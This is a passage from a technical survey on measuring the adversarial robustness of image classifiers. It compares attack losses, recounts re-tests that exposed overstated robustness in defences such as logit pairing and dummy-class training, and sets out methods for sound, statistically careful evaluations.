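The full version, MOS-8, uses eight losses. Four of them are cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and a boosted cross-entropy that also rewards confidence in the strongest wrong class. Earlier researchers found the other four by automated search over possible formulas. After an attack, the method checks which losses the same perturbations tend to satisfy. Guo and colleagues used this check to select a three-loss version, MOS-3*. They report that both versions outperform single-loss attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

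The approach adds a systematic way to identify redundant losses, whereas *Alternating Objectives* found by trial and error that the margin loss and DLR add little to each other. Using fewer losses also leaves more computation for each, since every extra perturbation in the set needs its own pass through the network at every step.

The formula as written depends on the scale of each loss, although Guo and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free. The smooth minimum gives the most weight to the loss with the lowest value. For the confident prediction, cross-entropy is 0.03, DLR is −0.58 and the margin loss is −3.88. With $\mu=1$ and one perturbation, the margin loss would get about 95% of the weight among these three because it is measured in logits. Rescaling the network's logits would change that share and therefore the direction of the attack. Putting the losses on a common scale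 before combining them would avoid this.

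## Defences that looked robust under weak attacks

A stronger attack usually lowers the measured accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network by a few points, but it has lowered that of some published defences by tens of points, occasionally to zero. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes two early cases. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several defences recently accepted at a leading machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking.

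### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial logit pairing penalises a network when its logits on a perturbed picture differ from its logits on the clean one. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, minimise

$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(z(x_i),z(x_i')\big)$$

where $J$ is the adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ pictures, $x_i'$ is the perturbed version of $x_i$, $D$ is an $\ell_2$ loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which compares probabilities instead of logits.

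On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 0.7% for standard training. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across eight attacks, all of which targeted either a random class or the least likely one. The attacks took at most ten steps and changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 per step, so the total movement was at most 20/255. The allowed range is 32/255 wide, so an attack starting near one edge couldn't reach the other. An attack starting at the centre needed at least eight steps to reach an edge, which left at most two more.

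In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) first ran the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released, and found that increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Under standard PGD with up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class on 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

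Logit pairing looked robust mainly because the attack used too few PGD steps. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. PGD could still get through this region, but it needed more steps than on a standard network.

The 27.9% and the 0.6% were measured on different networks, though. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their figures came from models they hadn't released. The re-test is still a strong reason to doubt the 27.9%.

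In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked a different released network, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and lowered its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. They also trained their own networks with both logit pairing and adversarial training, since the released ImageNet model had used only clean pictures in its main loss. When half the training pictures were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all of them were, it raised accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%, a difference of two pictures in a test set of 1,000.

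### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with each method on images with added Gaussian noise, then searched over PGD's step size and number of steps. They then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starts. The table gives percent accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

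| Training | Clean | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.2 | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 98.4 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |

The first attack uses the usual settings for MNIST. It makes the standard network misclassify every image, so a researcher could easily have assumed it was strong. On the squeezed network, it overstated robust accuracy by at least 65 percentage points.

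The number of restarts matters because the loss surface on these networks has many local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from all 10,000 starts for individual images and marked 2.30, above which a ten-class network must be wrong. On some images, PGD exceeded 2.30 only from certain starting points. If one start in a thousand succeeds on an image, PGD has about a 10% chance of finding the error with 100 starts and will almost certainly find it with 10,000.

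They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. It left 44.8% accuracy with clean pairing and 54.1% with squeezing. Both figures are well below those from default PGD, so SPSA would have raised suspicion, but they are still about ten times too high.

Every PGD run in the table maximised cross-entropy with the correct label. A margin loss might have needed fewer restarts, but Mosbach and colleagues didn't test one.

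Weak attacks could also rank the defences in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual budget, the network trained with logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, and the adversarially trained one kept 16.0%. With 400 larger steps and 100 restarts, their accuracy fell to 1.7% and 6.7%. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing, but without adversarial images in the main loss, kept 10.7%, more than either network trained with adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether such gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

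### AutoAttack on published defences

Both of those re-tests concern a single family of defences, but Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, along with several randomised defences. Thirteen of the 49 scored more than 10 points below their published accuracy, and eight of those scored more than 30 points below. Only one network scored above its published accuracy, by 0.03 points. Its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

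Some of the largest drops in accuracy were in networks trained with soft labels or altered losses. Feature scattering, by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, perturbs training images to shift the features of a whole batch instead of raising each image's classification loss. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the labels as well as the images. Tianyu Pang and colleagues replaced softmax cross-entropy with a different training loss, and released versions with and without adversarial training. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and includes the network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

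| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 48.96 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 36.58 | 29.73 | 26.93 |
| Altered loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Altered loss with adversarial training | 55.0 | 57.07 | 44.56 | 43.50 | 43.48 |
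| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |

For the first four networks, an attack of 100 adaptive steps with cross-entropy would have supported the published accuracy or a higher one. Switching to untargeted DLR lowered accuracy by 12 to 89 percentage points. The DLR attack used five starts and the cross-entropy attack used one, but four extra starts are unlikely to explain drops this large. These are the clearest cases of the attack loss itself causing a false result.

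Croce and Hein don't isolate the cause for each network. The 89-point gap on the network with the altered loss seems to come from saturation, because DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. On feature scattering, targeting one class at a time lowered accuracy by a further 12 points, so the untargeted attack probably often moved towards a class it couldn't reach.

Changing the attack loss doesn't always help. Chang Xiao and colleagues built a network whose output changes abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients are unreliable for attacks with any loss. They reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Targeted DLR reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. In a longer run of Square Attack on 500 images, accuracy was 8.0%.

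One MNIST network in the re-test had a published robust accuracy of 96.38%, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%. A proof shows that no later attack can lower it below 93.32%, so the original evaluation overstated the network's robustness by between 2.4 and 3.1 points.

### Dummy classes and the wrong target

AutoAttack can also overstate robustness if its losses target the wrong outputs. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a $K$-class network $K$ extra outputs, one dummy class for each real class. If the network predicts the dummy class for "cat", the system converts the prediction to "cat".

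DUCAT trains the network to assign perturbed pictures to dummy classes. The label for a clean picture gives a weight of 0.75 to its real class and 0.25 to the matching dummy class, while the label for a perturbed picture gives the full weight of 1 to the dummy class. On CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

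An attack that only pushes the network's prediction away from class $y$ can succeed by moving the image to $y$'s own dummy, which doesn't count as an error. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, its dummy 0.30, one real rival 0.06 and everything else 0.04. Cross-entropy puts 75% of its weight on the dummy and 15% on the rival, while the margin loss puts all its weight on the dummy.

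Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, propose a loss that pushes the picture away from both safe classes:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

Here $\tilde z$ stands for logits rescaled as in MIFPE, class $y+K$ is the dummy for class $y$, and the attack treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. DAWA is a cross-entropy attack with a soft target that puts $\alpha$ on the correct class and $1-\alpha$ on its dummy. If $c=1$ and the logits are not rescaled, $\alpha$ equals $p_y/(p_y+p_{y+K})$, and the gradient equals that of $-\log(p_y+p_{y+K})$, which is ordinary cross-entropy with the two safe classes merged into one. In the example above, this gives the real rival 60% of the weight on the wrong classes and the dummy none.

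The table gives percent accuracy at 8/255. The longer version of DAWA adds searches for individual wrong classes.

| Defence and dataset | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with DUCAT, CIFAR-10 | 62.71 | 73.03 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART with DUCAT, CIFAR-10 | 57.81 | 58.23 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
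| Adversarial training with DUCAT, CIFAR-100 | 29.56 | 48.60 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |

The margin loss does worse than cross-entropy on all three networks, as expected from the weights. If the DAWA figures are right, DUCAT made the first network much less robust, since ordinary adversarial training alone kept 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and tested PGD aimed at randomly chosen classes. This attack left the DUCAT network with 70.23% accuracy, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD, so they concluded that targeted attacks were less dangerous. But their targeted attack was very weak. It left the network without dummy classes with 73.02% accuracy, compared with 51.81% under untargeted PGD. The DUCAT network also scored lower than this ordinary network under the targeted attack, which might have been a warning.

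They also argue that an attacker with full access to the network still wouldn't know how the system converts dummy classes back to real ones. That could matter for a deployed system, although an attacker could probably work out the pairs by attacking a few labelled pictures and noting which dummy class the network assigns to each. The attacker's knowledge doesn't affect robust accuracy, which depends only on whether any perturbation within the budget causes an error.

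It is less clear whether AutoAttack itself fails here. An evaluator could combine each pair of outputs into one logit, $\max(z_k,z_{k+K})$, and run AutoAttack on the resulting $K$-class network. Moving an image into its own class's dummy would no longer count as a successful attack. Yu, Feng and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output isn't enough, but they give no AutoAttack result for it, so the 29-point gap could come largely from running AutoAttack on the wrong outputs.

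No independent repeat of the DAWA test has turned up, so these figures depend on one paper. They also vary within that paper. A figure caption gives 35.60% and 26.42% for the two versions of DAWA on the first network, and 56.80% for AutoAttack. The table's PGD and AutoAttack figures match the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues published, so they may not come from the same trained networks as the DAWA figures. These discrepancies are small compared with a 29-point drop, and anyone with the network and the perturbed images could check directly whether the network misclassifies them.

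### How training and selection favour a failing attack

Adversarial training can lower a network's loss in two ways. The network can learn to classify all inputs within the perturbation budget correctly, or its gradients can change so that the training attack misses the remaining errors. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes. If researchers then test the network with a similar attack, it will look robust in either case.

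Wang and colleagues deliberately produced such a defence by training their network with hard labels, which assigned clean pictures entirely to the real classes and perturbed pictures entirely to the dummy classes. Its accuracy was surprisingly high on clean pictures and under the ten-step PGD used in training, but collapsed under AutoAttack. A small change in the training schedule had a similar effect on the normal version. When they introduced the dummy classes at epoch 100 instead of 105, accuracy was up to 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD.

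Selecting the best of several networks can exaggerate robustness even if training doesn't. Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of a network that all have a true robust accuracy of 45%. The attack overstates this by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between versions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest measured accuracy among the 20 will be about 55.6% on average. By picking that version, the researcher selects the network on which the attack fails most, even without intending to mislead.

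Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. This was a sensible way to keep the test attacks out of the selection, but it risks keeping a version with masked gradients, as Gowal and colleagues warned. Fu and colleagues chose the extreme setting for their smoothing-trained network in much the same way.

Competition between papers probably also selects for defences whose robustness was overestimated. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, four of the five with the highest published robust accuracy lost between 24 and 40 points under AutoAttack, and only one of the five remained in the top five.

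### What ordinary adversarial training kept

Researchers also use PGD to develop and select ordinary adversarially trained networks, but these networks have kept most of their measured robustness. Under AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points of robust accuracy and the TRADES network lost 3.35. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, sixteen lost at most 5.74 points, with a median of 2.9, and most of these were trained with some form of adversarial training. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points.

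Drops in measured accuracy can be larger in harder settings. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell by 7 points on MNIST, by more than half on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and from 25.5% to 16.3% on Tiny ImageNet. "A few points" therefore fairly describes the drop for well-tested networks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but not for adversarial training in general.

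A defence that uses adversarial training can still get a falsely high robustness score if another part of the method misleads the attack. Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training both train on perturbed pictures, and both lost tens of percentage points. They still kept 37% and 27% accuracy, while several defences without adversarial training fell to nearly zero. The closest comparison is between the two networks with the altered loss, although their architectures also differ. Under AutoAttack, the version with adversarial training kept 43.48% accuracy and the version without it kept 0%.

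## How to run and read a comparison of attack losses

A fair comparison of attack losses changes only the loss and the step size, because the best step size for one loss may work poorly for another.

1. Put the network in evaluation mode and freeze its weights.
2. Choose the test images before running any attack, and use the same ones for every loss.
3. Give every loss the same perturbation budget, the same random starting points and the same number of gradient computations, counting those spent on restarts.
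4. Tune the step size for each loss on separate images, trying the same number of settings for each.
5. After every step, check whether the predicted class is wrong. Count an image as broken if it is wrong at any step, or if the network misclassified it before the attack.
6. Save the result for every image under every attack, as well as the totals.

Evaluation mode matters because of batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. In training mode, this layer uses the average and spread of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found that the published test of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues had left these layers unfrozen. Freezing them and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to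 at most 1%. This mistake is easy to make when copying an attack from training code. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* uses training mode by default to generate training images, but the choice of mode hardly matters there, changing accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points on six architectures.

Checking the predicted class at every step catches misclassifications that later steps undo. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image of the search even if only an earlier one was misclassified. On two defences with noisy gradients, this discarded a successful adversarial image in 23% and 33% of cases. Keeping the image with the highest loss can still miss errors, because the network may classify that image correctly and misclassify one with a lower loss.

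Counting clean errors also protects the comparison when an attack corrects some of the network's errors. This sometimes happened in one evaluation that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, because the attack moved images away from the predicted class instead of the correct one. The KL attack can do the same.

### The worst case for each image

The figure to report is the share of images that survive every attack. Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly throughout attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

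$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(x_i)\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_a(x_i)$$

The right side is the accuracy under the best single attack. Both sides are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the left side, which is smaller, is closer to the true value. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend the per-image figure but note that the two are often very close in practice.

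The robust accuracy under all the losses together falls further below the lowest single-loss accuracy when different losses fail on different images. In an invented example with 1,000 images, cross-entropy leaves 520 correctly classified, the smoothed loss leaves 530 and KL leaves 550, but only 500 are correctly classified under all three. The robust accuracy to report is 50.0%, rather than the 52.0% measured with cross-entropy alone.

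A ranking by average accuracy puts cross-entropy first and KL last, which might suggest dropping KL. But the same totals can come from very different results on individual images:

| Images still correct | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 520 | 520 |
| Smoothed loss alone | 530 | 530 |
| KL alone | 550 | 550 |
| Cross-entropy and smoothed loss | 520 | 500 |
| Cross-entropy and KL | 500 | 520 |
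| All three | 500 | 500 |

In case A, the smoothed loss breaks no images that cross-entropy missed, while KL breaks 20 more despite being the weakest attack on average. In case B, the smoothed loss breaks additional images and KL doesn't. Only the per-image results distinguish the two cases.

The combined attack also uses three times as much computation as cross-entropy alone, so a fair test of the extra losses is to run cross-entropy with three times as many starts. If that also leaves 500 images correct, the extra losses helped no more than extra starts would have.

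The best loss can also differ from one defence to another. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 100 images per defence. On a network trained by defensive distillation, accuracy was 99% under cross-entropy and 0% under DLR. On a defence that rejects suspicious images, it was 3% under cross-entropy and 68% under DLR. Testing with either loss alone would have made one of these defences look robust.

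Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, apply the per-image principle to attacks themselves. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, stopping each at 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network. For every image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack had found, and treated these together as one ideal attack. They then plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and scored each attack by

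$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of the tested and ideal attacks. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the ideal one on every image. None did when averaged over the networks, which supports combining attacks.

An attack's implementation can also change its score substantially. For $\ell_1$ budgets on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while a version that used five random starts instead of one scored about 26%, because the restarts used up the allowed passes. On ImageNet with $\ell_\infty$ budgets, one version scored 97% with DLR, its default loss, and another scored 39.1% with cross-entropy. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the same two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.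 A comparison of losses should therefore use one implementation and set the loss explicitly.

A score averaged over budgets can also hide differences at a particular budget. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD and its targeted version scored 97.5% and 97.6% across $\ell_\infty$ budgets, but they could still give different robust accuracies at 8/255.

### Sampling error and paired counts

Test images are a sample, so a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, this is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. A second sample of 1,000 similar images would usually give an accuracy within two or three points of the first, and a second sample of 10,000 would usually be within about one point. Using more images does not reduce the overestimate of robust accuracy from a weak attack.

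In the invented example, cross-entropy beats the smoothed loss by 10 images, or one point. If the two attacks had used separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the lead would mean little. With the same images, most of the uncertainty cancels, because an image that both attacks break, or neither breaks, doesn't affect the difference. If cross-entropy alone breaks $b$ images and the smoothed loss alone breaks $c$, then

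$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The standard error is 0.3 points in case A, where $b=10$ and $c=0$, and 0.7 points in case B, where $b=30$ and $c=20$. With counts this small, calculating the probability directly, as in McNemar's test, is better. If the losses were equally strong, each image that only one of them broke would be like a coin toss. All ten images in case A would go the same way about 0.2% of the time, while a split at least as uneven as the 30 to 20 in case B would occur about 20% of the time. The one-point lead is therefore convincing in case A but not in case B.

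Pairing doesn't remove the variation between random starts, so it is worth repeating the comparison with several sets of starts. A comparison on one network also can't show which loss is stronger in general, however many images we use.

### Looking for a weak attack

A fair comparison can still consist entirely of weak attacks. Carlini and colleagues list checks that would have exposed past mistakes, but warn that their recommendations are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Pintor and colleagues note that other researchers found flawed evaluations in 13 defences published after those guidelines. Pintor's group turned some of the checks into six automatic indicators of a failed attack. They ran plain cross-entropy PGD on 100 images, and it reduced accuracy to 0% on a standard network and 48% on an adversarially trained one without triggering any of the indicators.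 An attack can therefore trigger none of them and still miss the few errors that cross-entropy usually misses on adversarially trained networks.

**Zero gradients.** The simplest check is to record the share of gradient entries that are zero at each step, starting after the random displacement because the KL gradient is always zero at the clean image. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, gives an example with three MNIST digits and a distilled network. Cross-entropy PGD failed on all three digits after 200 steps. The tutorial plots the size of the gradient to find the cause, then switches to a loss based on the difference of logits, which succeeds on all three. Many zeros mean the attack hardly moved the image, but a nonzero gradient can still point the wrong way because of rounding or a smoothed label.

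**Rescaled logits.** Dividing the logits by several constants tests for saturation. A large drop in accuracy under attack, as on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, suggests that the scale of the logits was weakening the attack. If accuracy doesn't change, saturation is probably not the problem, but the gradients could be misleading for other reasons.

**More steps and restarts.** Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they expect attacks with a step size of one brightness level to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million. Pintor and colleagues' indicator warns when the last ten steps made at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. One defence that combined several networks had 48% accuracy under its original ten-step attack but 0% under 100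 steps.

The per-step class records show convergence more directly and require no extra computation. Durgule recorded the first step at which each image failed, and found that this separated networks of different robustness more clearly than loss or gradient direction did. This is expected, because adding up the failures gives the accuracy after each step. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If it has levelled off, the attack has stopped finding errors, but another loss might find more, as happened on the TRADES network.

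Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have been effective in past work. Ten is a reasonable minimum, but attacks on the squeezed MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues tested needed thousands.

**Increasing the budget** should never make an attack less successful, and a large enough budget should drive accuracy to zero. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, turning every image solid grey leaves at most 10% accuracy on a test set with ten equal classes. The step size has to grow with the budget, or the attack may fail because it can't move far enough from the original image.

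Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with no limit on perturbation size on ten images for each of six recent defences. Some attacks failed on every defence, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Cross-entropy does overstate the robustness of one of the six, the MMA network, by about eight points. But only two of the ten unlimited attacks failed on that network, compared with three to five on four of the others, so the number of failures may not indicate how large the overestimate is. An attack can get stuck far outside the normal budget even if it missed no errors inside it. Success at a large budget is also weak evidence that an evaluation is reliable, because an attack may succeed only at budgets far above 8/255 even when errors exist within 8/255.

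**Transferred examples.** Carlini and colleagues suggest making perturbations on a similar undefended network and on a strong adversarially trained one, then trying them on the defended network. If a transferred image fools the defended network after PGD failed on the same image, PGD missed an error. If none do, PGD may still have missed errors, because perturbations don't always transfer between networks. Against a defence that compressed images before classifying them, transferred examples left accuracy at 74%, while an attack that approximated the compression step's gradient left it at 1%.

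**Gradient-free search.** Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images to check for errors that PGD missed. Random sampling easily misses rare errors. If one perturbation in a billion fools the network, a million attempts have a 0.1% chance of finding one. Methods such as SPSA, which use the network's outputs to guide the search, are more efficient, but SPSA still missed about half of the errors on the squeezed network.

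### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks leave it uncertain whether there was anything for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues remove that uncertainty by changing the network so that every tested image has a known adversarial example. Their binarisation test works on one image at a time:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Sample some perturbed images well inside the budget and others on its edge.
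3. Train a new two-class output layer to put the clean image and inner samples in one class and the edge samples in the other. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have a similar range to the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on this modified network and check whether it finds an error.

The edge samples are adversarial examples by construction, so a failure must come from the attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random sampling with about as many queries, because a high score is weak evidence of a strong attack if random sampling does as well.

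The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, and stronger attacks have since broken all 13. The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' network scored only 0.04, and the corrected version scored 1.0. Two flawed evaluations passed. One was the attack that used the predicted label, a mistake the test can't catch because the new classifier is always right about the clean image. The test was too easy for the other, because random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time.

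Making the test harder might cause a good attack to fail it. Four of the stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random sampling then succeeds nearly as often, the attack is probably weak.

The main limitation for comparing losses is that the modified network has only two classes, so the test can't detect when an attack spreads its effort over many wrong classes. DLR must also be adapted because it needs a third logit. The test should still detect saturation, too few steps, and smoothed or KL attacks that start in the wrong direction.

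### When a cheap cross-entropy run is enough

A short cross-entropy PGD run is enough to show that a network is not robust, because every adversarial image it finds is a confirmed error, but high measured robust accuracy needs much more testing to confirm.

A run that takes little compute is also useful for following ordinary adversarial training, where it can reveal a collapse or a large difference between settings. *Bag of Tricks* tested ResNet-18 networks with both AutoAttack and ten-step PGD with five restarts. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered accuracy from 53.58% to 48.87% under PGD and from 48.51% to 44.04% under AutoAttack, so PGD was enough to show that Adam was worse.

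Accuracy under PGD was misleading when the change affected the training attack. Stopping that attack early raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and left accuracy under PGD almost unchanged, at 53.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%. Changes to the training labels, loss or attack, and any difference of only a few points, therefore need a stronger test on at least a few saved versions of the network.
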